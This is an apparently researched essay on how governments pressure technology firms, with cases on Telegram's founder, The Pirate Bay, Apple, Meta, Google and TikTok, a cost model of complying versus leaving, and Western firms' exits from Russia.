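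France arrested Durov, a French citizen, when he landed at Le Bourget airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. RBC's *Прокурор рассказала о продолжении расследования дела Дурова во Франции* reports 12 charges over Telegram's refusal to cooperate with the authorities and its alleged help to drug dealers, fraudsters and people sharing child pornography. A judge released him on bail of EUR 5 million, barred him from leaving France and ordered him to report to the police twice a week.

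Within a month of the arrest, Telegram announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules. Its earlier policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects. In the United States, it fulfilled 14 such requests in the first nine months of 2024 and had fulfilled 900 by the end of the year.

Durov has played down the change. He said in October 2024 that Telegram had been able to disclose such data since 2018, and that European requests had increased because more authorities had started using the right channel. He added that Telegram had already been meeting more than 2,000 requests a quarter in India, its largest market. The Indian figures show that the company cooperated with some governments before the arrest. But better use of a European channel can't explain the jump in the United States, so the arrest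 probably changed how Telegram behaved.

Telegram has continued to cooperate since France let Durov travel. Lautier reports in *Sept masculinistes jugés à Paris* that it handed over data on more than 22,000 users in 2025. In November 2026 a Paris court tried seven members of a Telegram channel that had called for the rape and murder of women. Telegram had closed the channel and supplied information that led investigators to 58 of the channel's members. The investigators had opened their inquiry in late 2025, around the time the travel ban ended.

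The case against Durov is still open. France lifted its restrictions on his travel in November 2025, and investigators questioned him a fourth time in July 2026, for more than six hours. Kommersant's *Взять почту, телефон, Telegram* reported that the investigation was still unfinished in mid-November. TASS's *Telegram co-founder says he faces multiple years in prison in France* reports Durov's claim that France is using criminal investigations to suppress free speech and privacy.

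Russia has been trying again since August 2025, when it began restricting Telegram, but its regulator said in February 2026 that Telegram was still not complying. Interfax's *Telegram оштрафован еще на 3,8 млн рублей за неудаление запрещенного контента* reports that Moscow courts imposed fines of more than 100 million roubles in six months of 2026. That is on the order of USD 1 million, which is small compared with the more than USD 1 billion of revenue that Durov says Telegram had in 2024. In July 2026 the Russian security service charged Durov with assisting terrorism because Telegram had not removed certain channels and bots.

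Telegram has held out against Russia, which could threaten its access to a large number of users, but it changed its policy after France arrested its founder, Durov, and could keep him from going home. The comparison isn't exact, because Russia wants Telegram to remove political content as well as help with criminal cases, and Durov may object more strongly to that. Still, France's leverage came from its hold over Durov, which it had only because he flew there.

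### The Pirate Bay

The Pirate Bay is the best counterexample to Goldsmith and Wu's argument. A group of Swedish activists started the site in 2003. It helps people find copies of films, music and software, most of them shared without the copyright owners' permission. In 2007 it tried to buy Sealand, but the Bates family would not sell to people they associated with copyright theft.

Swedish police seized The Pirate Bay's servers in 2006, but the site was back online within three days. In 2009 a Stockholm court sentenced three of the men behind the site and a businessman who had helped fund it to a year in prison each. An appeals court later shortened three of the sentences but raised the damages to 46 million kronor, around USD 6.5 million at the time. Police raided the site again in December 2014. It returned after about seven weeks and was still online ten years after the raid.

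The site could recover quickly because it stored so little. Users copied films directly from one another's computers, so the site never held them. In 2012 it replaced the small files that started these downloads with short links, so the whole collection could fit on a memory stick. It also began renting space from ordinary cloud companies, which did not know what they were hosting. If one of them found out and closed the account, the operators could put a copy somewhere else.

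HavenCo had told its customers exactly where their data was and asked them to trust the platform's defences. The Pirate Bay instead hid its location and made sure that losing any one copy would do little harm. It had no expensive building to protect and no landlord who could take over its operations.

States still had some power over the site. Courts in Britain and several other countries ordered internet providers to block it, which probably kept some people away, though others used copies at different addresses. Thai police caught one of the convicted men at the border with Laos, and Cambodia deported another to Sweden. All three founders eventually went to prison, but the site survived because other people, who stayed anonymous, could run it.

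This way of operating limits what The Pirate Bay can do as a business. It has had millions of visitors, but a Swedish company's plan to buy it in 2009 for 60 million kronor, less than USD 8 million, fell through. Anonymous operators can't easily borrow from a bank or hire staff openly, and the same would be true of software without an owner. When the site went offline in 2014, a rival put up a copy within days, and The Pirate Bay's operators could hardly have gone to court to stop it.

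## When a large market sets terms, do foreign technology firms comply or leave?

Foreign technology firms mostly comply when a large market sets terms. Those that refuse usually withdraw the product the law covers and keep selling everything else. Unlike HavenCo or The Pirate Bay, firms such as Apple, Google and Meta have offices, staff and bank accounts that governments can threaten in many of the countries that regulate them.

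### A rule for staying or leaving

On money alone, a firm stays in a market if

margin + stranded assets > cost of complying + cost of other states asking for the same

The margin is the sales the firm would lose by leaving, minus the costs it would no longer have to pay. Stranded assets are those, such as data centres and long leases, that the firm couldn't sell at a fair price or use elsewhere. The last term is included because a firm that gives in to one government shows others that pressure works.

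Suppose a messaging company earns a margin of USD 3 billion a year in a large country and USD 50 million a year in a small one. Each country demands a version of the app that follows its rules on storing data and removing posts. Building and running that version costs USD 200 million over five years in either country. The company also thinks that giving in could lead ten other states to make their own demands. It estimates a 20 per cent chance of this for each state, at a cost of USD 300 million each time, so the expected cost is USD 600 million.

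| Over five years, USD million | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 15,000 | 250 |
| Stranded assets | 1,000 | 20 |
| Total lost by leaving | 16,000 | 270 |
| Cost of complying | 200 | 200 |
| Expected cost of other states' demands | 600 | 600 |
| Total cost of staying | 800 | 800 |
| Decision | Comply | Leave |

The company would leave the small country even if the special version cost nothing, because 600 is more than 270. If it had no other states to worry about, it would stay, because 270 is more than 200.

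The 600 is also the least reliable number in the table, because only demands that the company's compliance provokes should count, and other states may make the same demand whatever the company does.

A firm has less to lose by refusing if it can withdraw a single product. It loses the profit on that product and on anything else customers stop buying as a result, but keeps the rest of its business. If the state instead orders the owner to sell, as the United States did with TikTok, the owner loses the business by complying.

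### Firms that complied

Apple has accepted terms in China that conflict with what it promises customers elsewhere. A cybersecurity law that took effect in June 2017 required many companies to store Chinese users' data in China. On 28 February 2018 Apple transferred operation of iCloud, its online storage service, for customers in mainland China to a state-owned company in Guizhou province. It also moved their encryption keys to China, so the Chinese authorities no longer had to go through US courts to ask for data. US law limits what Apple can give a foreign government. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Apple had got around this by making the Guizhou company the legal owner of the data.

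Apple has also removed apps from its Chinese store at the government's request. In July 2017 it took down many virtual private network (VPN) apps, which people use to get around internet blocks. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp, Threads, Signal and Telegram.

In the 2017 financial year, Apple had sales of USD 44.8 billion in Greater China (which in its accounts includes Hong Kong and Taiwan), almost a fifth of its total. Contractors also assembled most iPhones in China, so a serious dispute could have left Apple short of phones to sell worldwide. With that much at stake, the rule predicts that Apple would accept far more expensive demands than these.

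In 2024 X, Elon Musk's social network, refused a Brazilian Supreme Court judge's orders to block certain accounts, but gave in within six weeks. The judge, Alexandre de Moraes, had accused the accounts of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative. On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block the site until X obeyed his orders, paid its fines and named a new representative. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX.

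X had more than 20 million users in Brazil, and its rival Bluesky gained about two million users within days of the ban. X then blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid 28.6 million reais (about USD 5 million) in fines. Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October.

The rule fits this outcome, but it doesn't explain why X refused at first, since complying would have cost little from the start. Musk may have expected the court to back down, or cared more about his reputation as a defender of free speech than about a few weeks of Brazilian advertising revenue. Moraes also made refusing more expensive by freezing Starlink's accounts, because Musk now stood to lose money in a second company.

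Apple resisted the European Union for longer. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law, places special duties on very large platforms, known as gatekeepers. It requires Apple to let app developers direct customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store and to allow rival app stores on the iPhone. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple EUR 500 million for restrictions that kept customers from using cheaper alternatives, according to ABC Color's *La CE da la bienvenida a las nuevas condiciones de Apple* (2026). On 8 July 2026 Apple lost a court challenge to its gatekeeper status for the App Store and iOS, the iPhone's operating system (iClarified, *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules*, 2026).

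Six weeks later Apple announced new terms for the EU, which took effect on 1 October. *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Apple dropped a fee it had charged for each installation of an app. Asianet Newsable's *Apple Overhauls EU App Store Policies to Settle Long-Standing Antitrust Dispute* lists the new commissions. If a customer spends EUR 100 on digital items in a game from a large developer, Apple now takes the following:

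| How the customer pays | Apple's commission, EUR |
|---|---|
| Through Apple, in an app from the App Store | 26 (previously 30) |
| Through another payment company, in an app from the App Store | 20 |
| On a website that the app links to | 15 |
| In an app from a rival store or the web | 5 |

The Commission welcomed the terms and said it would watch how Apple applied them. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite and runs a rival app store, called the commissions "junk fees". According to Astera's *ЕС одобрил изменения App Store, Epic Games назвала новые сборы Apple «мусорными»*, Epic argues that the DMA entitles developers to link to their own websites for free. If Epic is right, Apple has persuaded the Commission to accept less than the law requires.

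Apple told investors in 2024 that the EU brought in only about 7 per cent of its App Store revenue. But it can't easily sell iPhones without an App Store, so refusing to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) would also have put its European phone sales at risk. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a firm's worldwide sales. Apple has been more willing to withhold optional features. It cited the DMA when it kept its AI features off European iPhones until April 2025, about six months after their US launch.

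### Firms that withdrew one product

Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023. Canada had just passed the Online News Act, which requires Meta and Google to pay publishers for news on their platforms. The government estimated from its draft rules that Meta would owe about CAD 62 million a year and Google about CAD 172 million. Google agreed to pay CAD 100 million a year in return for an exemption.

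The two firms probably chose differently because news is worth more to Google. People use search engines to look for news, so a search engine that left it out would be worse. Facebook can show them posts from friends instead, and early traffic data showed little change in Canadians' use of it after it blocked news.

Meta also argues that news adds little value to its platforms. Kevin Desjardins, the president of the Canadian Association of Broadcasters, sees an "obvious contradiction" between this claim and new terms of service that seemed to let Meta use material from publishers' websites. Meta replied that the terms cover only its ads and business products and give it no new rights (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta's new terms of service*). Either way, Meta has gone more than three years without paying to restore news, which is strong evidence that news is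 worth less to it than the price.

Canada may now give way to Meta. In November 2026 Politico reported that the two had been close to a deal before Canada's trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Under the reported terms (Karadeglija, 2026, *Miller declines comment on reported Meta deal to restore news content*), Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two positions at the organisation that distributes Google's money, in return for an exemption from the Act. Two salaries would cost far less than CAD 62 million a year, though the commercial deals might have added to Meta's costs.

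The report relied on one unnamed official, and Marc Miller, the minister responsible, would not discuss the talks. But *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026) notes that Miller had recently failed to defend the Act, saying that it and another media law "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would". Meta's head of public policy in Canada expects the trade talks to settle the matter. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) describes her comments as a pressure tactic and predicts that Canada will weaken or repeal the law, as it repealed its digital services tax in 2025. If that happens, Meta will have won by waiting for its home government to bargain for it.

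Australia had already gone through a much shorter version of this dispute. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news there for about a week over a similar law, and also took down the pages of some health departments and emergency services. The government then agreed to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it. Facebook restored news and signed deals, so the government never applied the law to it. In March 2024 Meta said it would not renew those deals. By then Canada had copied much of the Australian law, and this kind of copying makes firms reluctant to give in to the first state that makes a demand.

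Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, its strongest iCloud encryption, in Britain. This optional feature keeps the encryption keys for backups, photos and notes on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read that data. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to maintain the ability to read it. The order would have covered customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

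Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users that February. Existing users could keep it for the time being, but Apple's support page, quoted in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026), says they will have to turn it off to keep using their accounts. Tsai also quotes the writer Alexander Cohen, who argues that Apple met its legal obligation without building a backdoor. That can't be true if the order covered the whole world, because users in other countries still have the feature.

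Britain withdrew that order after the US government objected, then issued a second one that covered only British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple has challenged this one too. On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, confirmed that Apple had received a notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and will hear that question in the first half of 2027.

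The first order was hard for Apple to accept because it applied worldwide. Apple could have lost customers in every market by weakening encryption for every iPhone user, but it probably lost few sales by withdrawing an optional feature in Britain. The US government had its own reason to help Apple, since the order threatened Americans' data.

### Services that left China

Google opened a censored Chinese search engine in 2006. On 12 January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of human rights activists, and said it was no longer willing to censor results. On 22 March it began sending users of its Chinese site to an uncensored one in Hong Kong.

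Analysts put Google's Chinese revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year, no more than about 2.5 per cent of its total. Google had roughly a third of the Chinese search market, far behind its local rival Baidu. Leaving would cost Google little revenue at first, but China already had more than 380 million internet users and the number was growing fast, so a firm that looked twenty years ahead might have stayed. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, said the censorship reminded him of the totalitarianism he had known there, and his view seems to have strongly influenced the decision to leave.

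Google kept some staff in China and continued to sell advertising to Chinese firms that wanted customers abroad. China has blocked Facebook since 2009, but Meta earned about USD 18 billion from advertisers based there in 2024, or 11 per cent of its revenue. The margin in the rule therefore excludes sales that a firm can still make from abroad.

By 2018 Google was working on a new censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. More than 1,000 employees signed a protest letter, politicians in Washington objected, and in July 2019 Google told the US Senate that it had ended the project. This opposition had made it harder for Google to comply with China's terms, even though the company had more reason to want the market than it did in 2010.

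LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, stayed in China longer. It opened a censored version there in 2014. In 2021 Chinese regulators made it suspend new sign-ups because it had not controlled political content well enough. Critics in the United States, meanwhile, attacked it for hiding American journalists' profiles from Chinese users. That October LinkedIn said it would close the network in China, citing a harder operating environment and stricter compliance requirements. It replaced the network with a jobs app that had no social feed, then closed that too in August 2023.

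LinkedIn had more than 50 million members in China but probably little revenue. Its owner, Microsoft, kept selling software there and running a censored version of its search engine, Bing. China brought in only about 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue in 2024, so firms do not always leave a market that brings them little revenue. A network on which people publish under their own names is harder to censor, and Microsoft could close LinkedIn there without losing its other customers.

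### Western firms in Russia

Western firms in Russia faced the opposite pressure after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Many of their home governments and customers wanted them to leave, and the Russian government made leaving difficult.

Evenett and Pisani (2023), in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, measured how many firms had left. They used the company database ORBIS to find Russian subsidiaries whose owners were registered in EU or G7 countries. They found 2,405 subsidiaries with 1,404 owners, according to IMD, the Swiss business school where Pisani is a professor. They counted only completed exits because, as they explain in IPS Journal's *A reality check on divestment from Russia*, firms may break a promise to leave, and a firm that has only suspended operations still has obligations to its staff and suppliers.

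By the end of November 2022, 8.5 per cent of the owners, or about 120 firms, had divested at least one Russian subsidiary. The researchers accept that the evidence could support a figure from 5 to 13 per cent. Even these low figures include firms that sold one subsidiary but kept others. On the other hand, the researchers classified owners by where they were registered, so a Russian business that owned its operations through a company in Cyprus might have counted as an EU firm, and it would have had little reason to leave.

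A team at Yale had meanwhile listed over 1,000 companies that had "curtailed operations" in Russia. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies* describes the dispute, but both figures can be right, because a retailer that closed its shops but kept its Russian company would be on Yale's list without counting as a completed exit.

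Later counts disagree for similar reasons. wiiw's *Foreign capital in Russia*, from an economic research institute in Vienna, found that 9.5 per cent of foreign companies had fully left after two years of war. KSE Institute's *80th issue of the regular digest on impact of foreign companies' exit* (2026), from a Ukrainian research centre, counts 565 full exits by July 2026. Its database lists about 4,300 companies and organisations, but many only traded with Russia or never had an office there, so the institute recommends using the roughly 1,646 groups with known revenue in Russia instead. The Kyiv Independent's *62% of foreign companies from 'unfriendly' states exit Russia amid war* reports a much higher figure from the consulting firm Kept, which looked only at large firms from countries that Russia considers unfriendly.

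| Count | Date | Firms covered | Share that had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenett and Pisani | November 2022 | 1,404 EU and G7 owners | 8.5% (at least one subsidiary) |
| wiiw | Early 2024 | Foreign companies | 9.5% |
| Kept | End of 2024 | Just over 300 large firms from "unfriendly" countries | 62% |
| KSE Institute, whole database | July 2026 | About 4,300 companies and organisations | 13.1% |
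| KSE Institute, known Russian revenue | July 2026 | About 1,646 groups | 34% |

The last row is the best guide to how many foreign groups with a real business in Russia have left, though it also includes groups from countries that didn't press them to leave. Exits have slowed. The Kyiv School of Economics' *The practice of forced seizures of foreign businesses in Russia is intensifying* (2026) counted 80 in 2025, and the institute found only 18 in the first half of 2026.

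### What Russia charges firms to leave

A firm from a country Russia deems unfriendly needs official permission to sell its Russian business. Since late 2024 it has had to sell at a discount of at least 60 per cent, and the state takes a 35 per cent exit tax. Realtid's *Fast i Ryssland*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the authorities have sometimes demanded an 80 per cent discount and that there are only about half a dozen realistic buyers.

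Russia calculates the tax on the appraised value, not the sale price. If a business valued at 100 sells for the maximum of 40 and the seller pays the tax of 35, the seller keeps 5. Even that money may end up in a restricted account that the seller can't use. IPG Photonics, an American laser maker, sold its Russian business in 2024 for USD 51.1 million, although the business had USD 74 million in cash.

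Russia has also made exits harder to reverse. Some firms, such as Renault, sold their businesses with an option to buy them back. Renault sold its stake in the carmaker Avtovaz for one rouble in 2022 and had six years to repurchase it. Under a new law reported in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин ввел судебный механизм запрета на возвращение зарубежного бизнеса в РФ* (2026), courts can cancel such options if the price was not a market price and the former owner publicly supported sanctions. The state has sued some buyers for further payments on old deals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Authorities Review Foreign Company Exit Deals* (2026). These lawsuits may make future buyers more cautious.

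Staying in Russia was profitable at first. BOFIT (2023), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, cites an estimate that the firms that stayed earned about USD 14 billion there in 2022. But the combined net income of the foreign firms that KSE Institute tracks fell by 41 per cent in 2025, to USD 11.5 billion, while their profit tax fell by only 11 per cent.

Staying in Russia has also become dangerous. In January 2026 the Russian state took control of four factories belonging to Rockwool, a Danish insulation maker that had stayed but cut its Russian subsidiary off from the rest of the group. Rockwool wrote off EUR 469 million. President Putin put the Russian businesses of Nestlé, Auchan and Metro under temporary management in September, followed in October by those of five more manufacturers, including the French flooring company Tarkett. Сега's *Путин конфискува активите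 на още 5 международни компании* notes that the seized firms had justified staying by saying they provided vital services. UA.News' *Putin transferred the assets of five foreign companies to a Russian businessman* notes that the five manufacturers' foreign owners still have legal title but no longer run the businesses.

Stranded assets are a reason to stay only if the firm can keep them by staying. Suppose a business is worth 100 to its owner if kept and 5 if sold. On financial grounds alone, the owner should stay unless the chance of losing everything is above 95 per cent. If restrictions on taking profits out of Russia reduce the value of staying to 25, the threshold falls to 80 per cent. The exit charges may therefore explain why many firms remain even after the seizures.

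### How well does the rule predict what firms do?

Market size predicts Apple's behaviour in China and the EU better than it predicts the other cases. It seems to matter at least as much whether a firm can drop the product without hurting the rest of its business. Meta could remove news and keep its advertisers, but Apple couldn't remove the App Store and expect to keep selling iPhones.

Firms find it harder to accept demands that reach beyond a state's own territory. China asked Apple to store Chinese customers' data in China, which left Apple's service elsewhere unchanged. Britain's first order would have affected customers who had never been to Britain, so Apple had to weigh the British market against all its others.

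The Russian evidence only partly fits the rule. Evenett and Pisani found that the firms that left by late 2022 tended to be less profitable than those that stayed, as the rule predicts. The firms that left accounted for 6.5 per cent of the profits of all the EU and G7 firms in the study but 15.3 per cent of the employees. The employee share does not fit the rule, because firms with large workforces should have had more to lose by leaving. The researchers suggest that large employers may be easier targets for campaigners, so damage to a firm's reputation elsewhere could have outweighed its losses in Russia.

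Home governments mattered too. By November 2022, 15.8 per cent of US firms had left Russia, compared with 5.3 per cent of German ones. KSE Institute considers a firm's country of origin the most important factor in its decision, because firms from countries that imposed sanctions are much more likely to leave. Sanctions made some business illegal however much it earned, so firms couldn't weigh them like an ordinary cost.

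The rule is also easy to fit to a case afterwards, because firms don't publish what they think compliance would cost or how many other states they expect to follow. Anyone can explain a refusal by assuming that the firm expected many states to follow. A proper test would need estimates made before the firm decided.

The cases that reach the news are also a biased sample. A firm that quietly removes an app or hands over data attracts little attention, and so does one that decides never to enter a country. The news therefore overrepresents public fights, and the true share of compliance is probably higher than these cases suggest. Evenett and Pisani saw the effect of such coverage in Russia. Reports of a mass exodus had led them to expect widespread divestment, but they found little of it when they started from a list of owners instead of headlines.

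Small states can improve their chances by making the same demand together. If twenty countries like the small one in the example accepted a single version of the app, the messaging company would lose 5,400 by leaving them all. Complying would cost 800 even if the company expected demands from other states, so it would stay. The EU makes demands on behalf of its members in this way when it enforces the DMA. Australia and Canada made similar demands two years apart, so Meta could deal with them one at a time.

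## Can a large market force a foreign owner to sell?

A country with a large market can make a foreign owner give up most of a local business, but it may not get the underlying technology if the owner's home state objects. The United States has two laws it can use to make a foreign owner either sell or lose access to the market.

### Two US instruments

The older tool is review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury. CFIUS examines deals that give a foreigner control of a US business and, since 2020, some smaller stakes in firms with sensitive technology or personal data. If it sees a threat to national security, it can negotiate conditions with the buyer or ask the president to block the deal. Firms don't have to report most deals, but CFIUS can review an unreported one years after it closed, and the president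 can then order the buyer to sell. Courts can't review the president's security findings, but an appeals court ruled in 2014 that the buyer must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it.

CFIUS needs a transaction to review, so it generally can't act against a foreign company that builds its own app and offers it to Americans. Congress addressed this gap in April 2024 by passing the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. Its heaviest penalties are for app stores and hosting companies, which can owe up to USD 5,000 for each US user of a banned app. For an app with 170 million US users, the maximum is USD 850 billion.

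| | CFIUS review | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Foreign purchases of US businesses, and some smaller stakes | Apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Who decides | The president, on the committee's advice | Congress named TikTok and its parent ByteDance; the president can add other apps |
| Who must act | The foreign owner | App stores and hosting companies, unless the owner sells |

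### Grindr

CFIUS had little trouble forcing the sale of Grindr, a California-based dating app for gay men. Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought about 60 per cent of Grindr in 2016 for USD 93 million and the rest in 2018 for USD 152 million, without asking CFIUS to review either purchase. CFIUS did not publish its reasons for forcing the sale, but Grindr held its users' locations, private messages and in some cases HIV status, which a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail. In 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell by June 2020, and in March 2020 it found a group of investors who paid USD 608.5 million.

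Kunlun sold Grindr for about two and a half times what it had paid, so a forced sale doesn't have to mean a low price. Kunlun had more than a year to sell, and Grindr had been a complete American company before Kunlun bought it. The new owners didn't need any technology from China, so the Chinese government had little reason or opportunity to interfere.

### The 2020 orders against TikTok

TikTok was much harder to separate from its owner, ByteDance. In August 2020 President Trump issued two orders against it. The first used emergency economic powers to ban certain transactions with ByteDance. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts that federal courts blocked the bans before they took effect because they exceeded the president's powers. The emergency law does not let a president restrict the exchange of informational materials such as films and photographs, and the judges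 held that this limit protected TikTok's videos.

The second order required ByteDance to sell everything it used to run TikTok in the United States. It relied on the CFIUS process, because ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, a video app with many American users, in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. ByteDance sued, but no court struck this order down. In February 2021 an appeals court paused the case so that the Biden administration could review the order and negotiate.

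ByteDance then offered a plan called Project Texas, which would have stored US users' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let US officials examine the code (Gordon 2026, *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*). The government decided this was not enough, and Congress passed the 2024 law.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The law gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to complete a "qualified divestiture". A divestiture qualified only if the president determined that a foreign adversary would no longer control TikTok and that TikTok's US business would have no operational relationship with ByteDance. The second condition ruled out any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which videos a person sees.

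TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The government did not dispute that a sale within the deadline was not commercially feasible, so the law was in effect a ban. The court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025.

The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied. Under its strict test, a law that targets speech because of its message needs a compelling reason and must restrict as little speech as possible. The court applied a more lenient test because the government's main aim was to stop China from collecting Americans' data, regardless of what the videos said. TikTok could collect private messages, precise locations and the contents of users' contact lists, and Chinese law could require ByteDance to hand over the data it held.

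TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information. The court deferred to Congress's judgement of the risk. It also held that the government did not have to use a weaker remedy, such as limits on data sharing, as long as the one it chose was not substantially broader than necessary.

The government had also argued that China could secretly change what Americans saw on TikTok. The court did not rule on this argument because it believed Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed that decision and wrote that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The ruling therefore gives little support to a government that wants to force a sale because it dislikes what a platform shows.

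### A year of extensions

TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of 18 January, for several hours according to Fortune (2025). Trump, who was about to return to office, had promised to delay the ban. On his first day he ordered a pause of 75 days, which he extended in April, June and September. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* gives the end of the last extension as 23 January 2026. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

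Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their US app stores until mid-February 2025, even though Trump had said he would not enforce the law. They would have faced enormous penalties if he or a later president changed course. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to reassure Apple, Google, Oracle and other firms. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) objects that her reasoning would let a president set aside Congress's decisions on foreign affairs whenever they were inconvenient.

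An owner who doubts a threat has good reason to wait. Suppose a foreign company's video app is worth 40 in the large country, and the company sees a 50 per cent chance that the government will carry out its ban. Waiting is worth 20, so the company should refuse any lower offer. If the buyer would also get the algorithm and use it to compete in other countries, costing the company 15, the company should refuse any offer below 35.

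The company would accept a lower price if it were certain of the ban, because it would gain nothing by waiting. It would also accept less if it could license the algorithm for use in one country only, because it would no longer have to fear competition abroad. ByteDance never faced a certain ban for long, but it did get a licensing deal.

### What ByteDance gave up

The deal closed on 22 January 2026. A new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over US users' data and most of TikTok's US operations. Oracle is an American cloud computing company, Silver Lake an American private equity firm, and MGX an investment firm from Abu Dhabi.

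| Owner of the joint venture | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake | 15% |
| MGX | 15% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| Other investors | 5% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

Half of the venture therefore belongs to ByteDance or to affiliates of investors that already owned part of ByteDance. The law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from that country hold at least 20 per cent, so ByteDance kept almost the largest stake the law allows.

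The venture moderates content for US users and stores their data with Oracle, which also reviews the code. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which retrains it on US data. Duffy (2026), in *The deal to secure TikTok’s future in the US has finally closed*, reports that the global TikTok business, which ByteDance controls, still runs advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the United States.

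Vice President JD Vance valued the venture at about USD 14 billion. In *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban*, Jacobs reports that analysts had earlier valued TikTok's US business at USD 35 billion to 50 billion. But their estimates included advertising and e-commerce, which ByteDance kept, so the gap doesn't measure ByteDance's loss from selling under pressure.

ByteDance may also keep much of the venture's profit. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the licence fee could be as much as half of the venture's US profits. If the venture made 100 before paying that fee, ByteDance would receive 50 for the algorithm and 19.9 per cent of the other 50, or about 60. With a fee that large, an owner can sell four fifths of a company and still collect most of its profit. A smaller fee would leave ByteDance with less.

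Before Congress acted, Project Texas had offered local data storage, an independent board and inspection of the code. Gordon considers ownership the key difference between that plan and the final deal. The threat of a ban led to a change of owners and a stronger local role in running the algorithm, but Project Texas had already offered much of the rest of the deal.

### How separate is TikTok now?

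The algorithm licence is hard to reconcile with the law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, argues in *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026) that TikTok has kept its ties to China. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Markey says the deal violates "the spirit, if not the letter, of the law".

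CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* notes that Congress let the president decide what counted as a qualified divestiture. Trump approved the plan in September 2025. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, his order gave the venture control over the operation of the algorithm, content moderation and code. That is a real change if the venture runs its own copy of the algorithm without help from ByteDance's engineers, but a much smaller one if it needs them to keep the copy working.

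Politico reported on 9 October 2026 that employees in the two businesses still work together. menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), a French summary of the investigation, says that US staff regularly work with ByteDance's international teams on new features, moderation and the detection of dangerous content. They also still use Lark, ByteDance's workplace messaging app, although they are told not to send sensitive information through certain internal tools. The law was meant to end operational ties like these. Congress also feared spying, but Politico presented no proof that the Chinese authorities can see US users' data or control what TikTok recommends to them.

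Some continuity was likely anyway. Silver Lake names Adam Presser as the venture's chief executive and Will Farrell as its head of security, and both had worked for TikTok. The app also still shows Americans videos from other countries, so the two businesses have to coordinate.

The US government now allows TikTok on its own devices. A 2022 law had banned the app from them, along with any successor from "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, concluded that "owned" meant a controlling stake, so the ban did not cover the joint venture's version. Techdirt, a technology blog, objected that on a plain reading the law still banned the app. The opinion concedes that the law could be read more strictly because it has no exception for divestitures. Vought (2026),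 the head of the White House budget office, formally lifted the ban on 10 August in *Rescission of M-23-13*.

The opinion is weak evidence that TikTok is now independent, because its account of the safeguards relies on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel, who had an obvious interest in the outcome.

### China's veto over the algorithm

In August 2020, shortly after Trump acted against ByteDance, China prepared for a forced sale. It added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of export-restricted technologies, according to The Straits Times' *A TikTok deal, finally*. ByteDance developed and maintained its algorithm in China, so it now needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm to an American buyer. If a US order required the sale and China refused permission, ByteDance would have to break one country's law or give up the US market.

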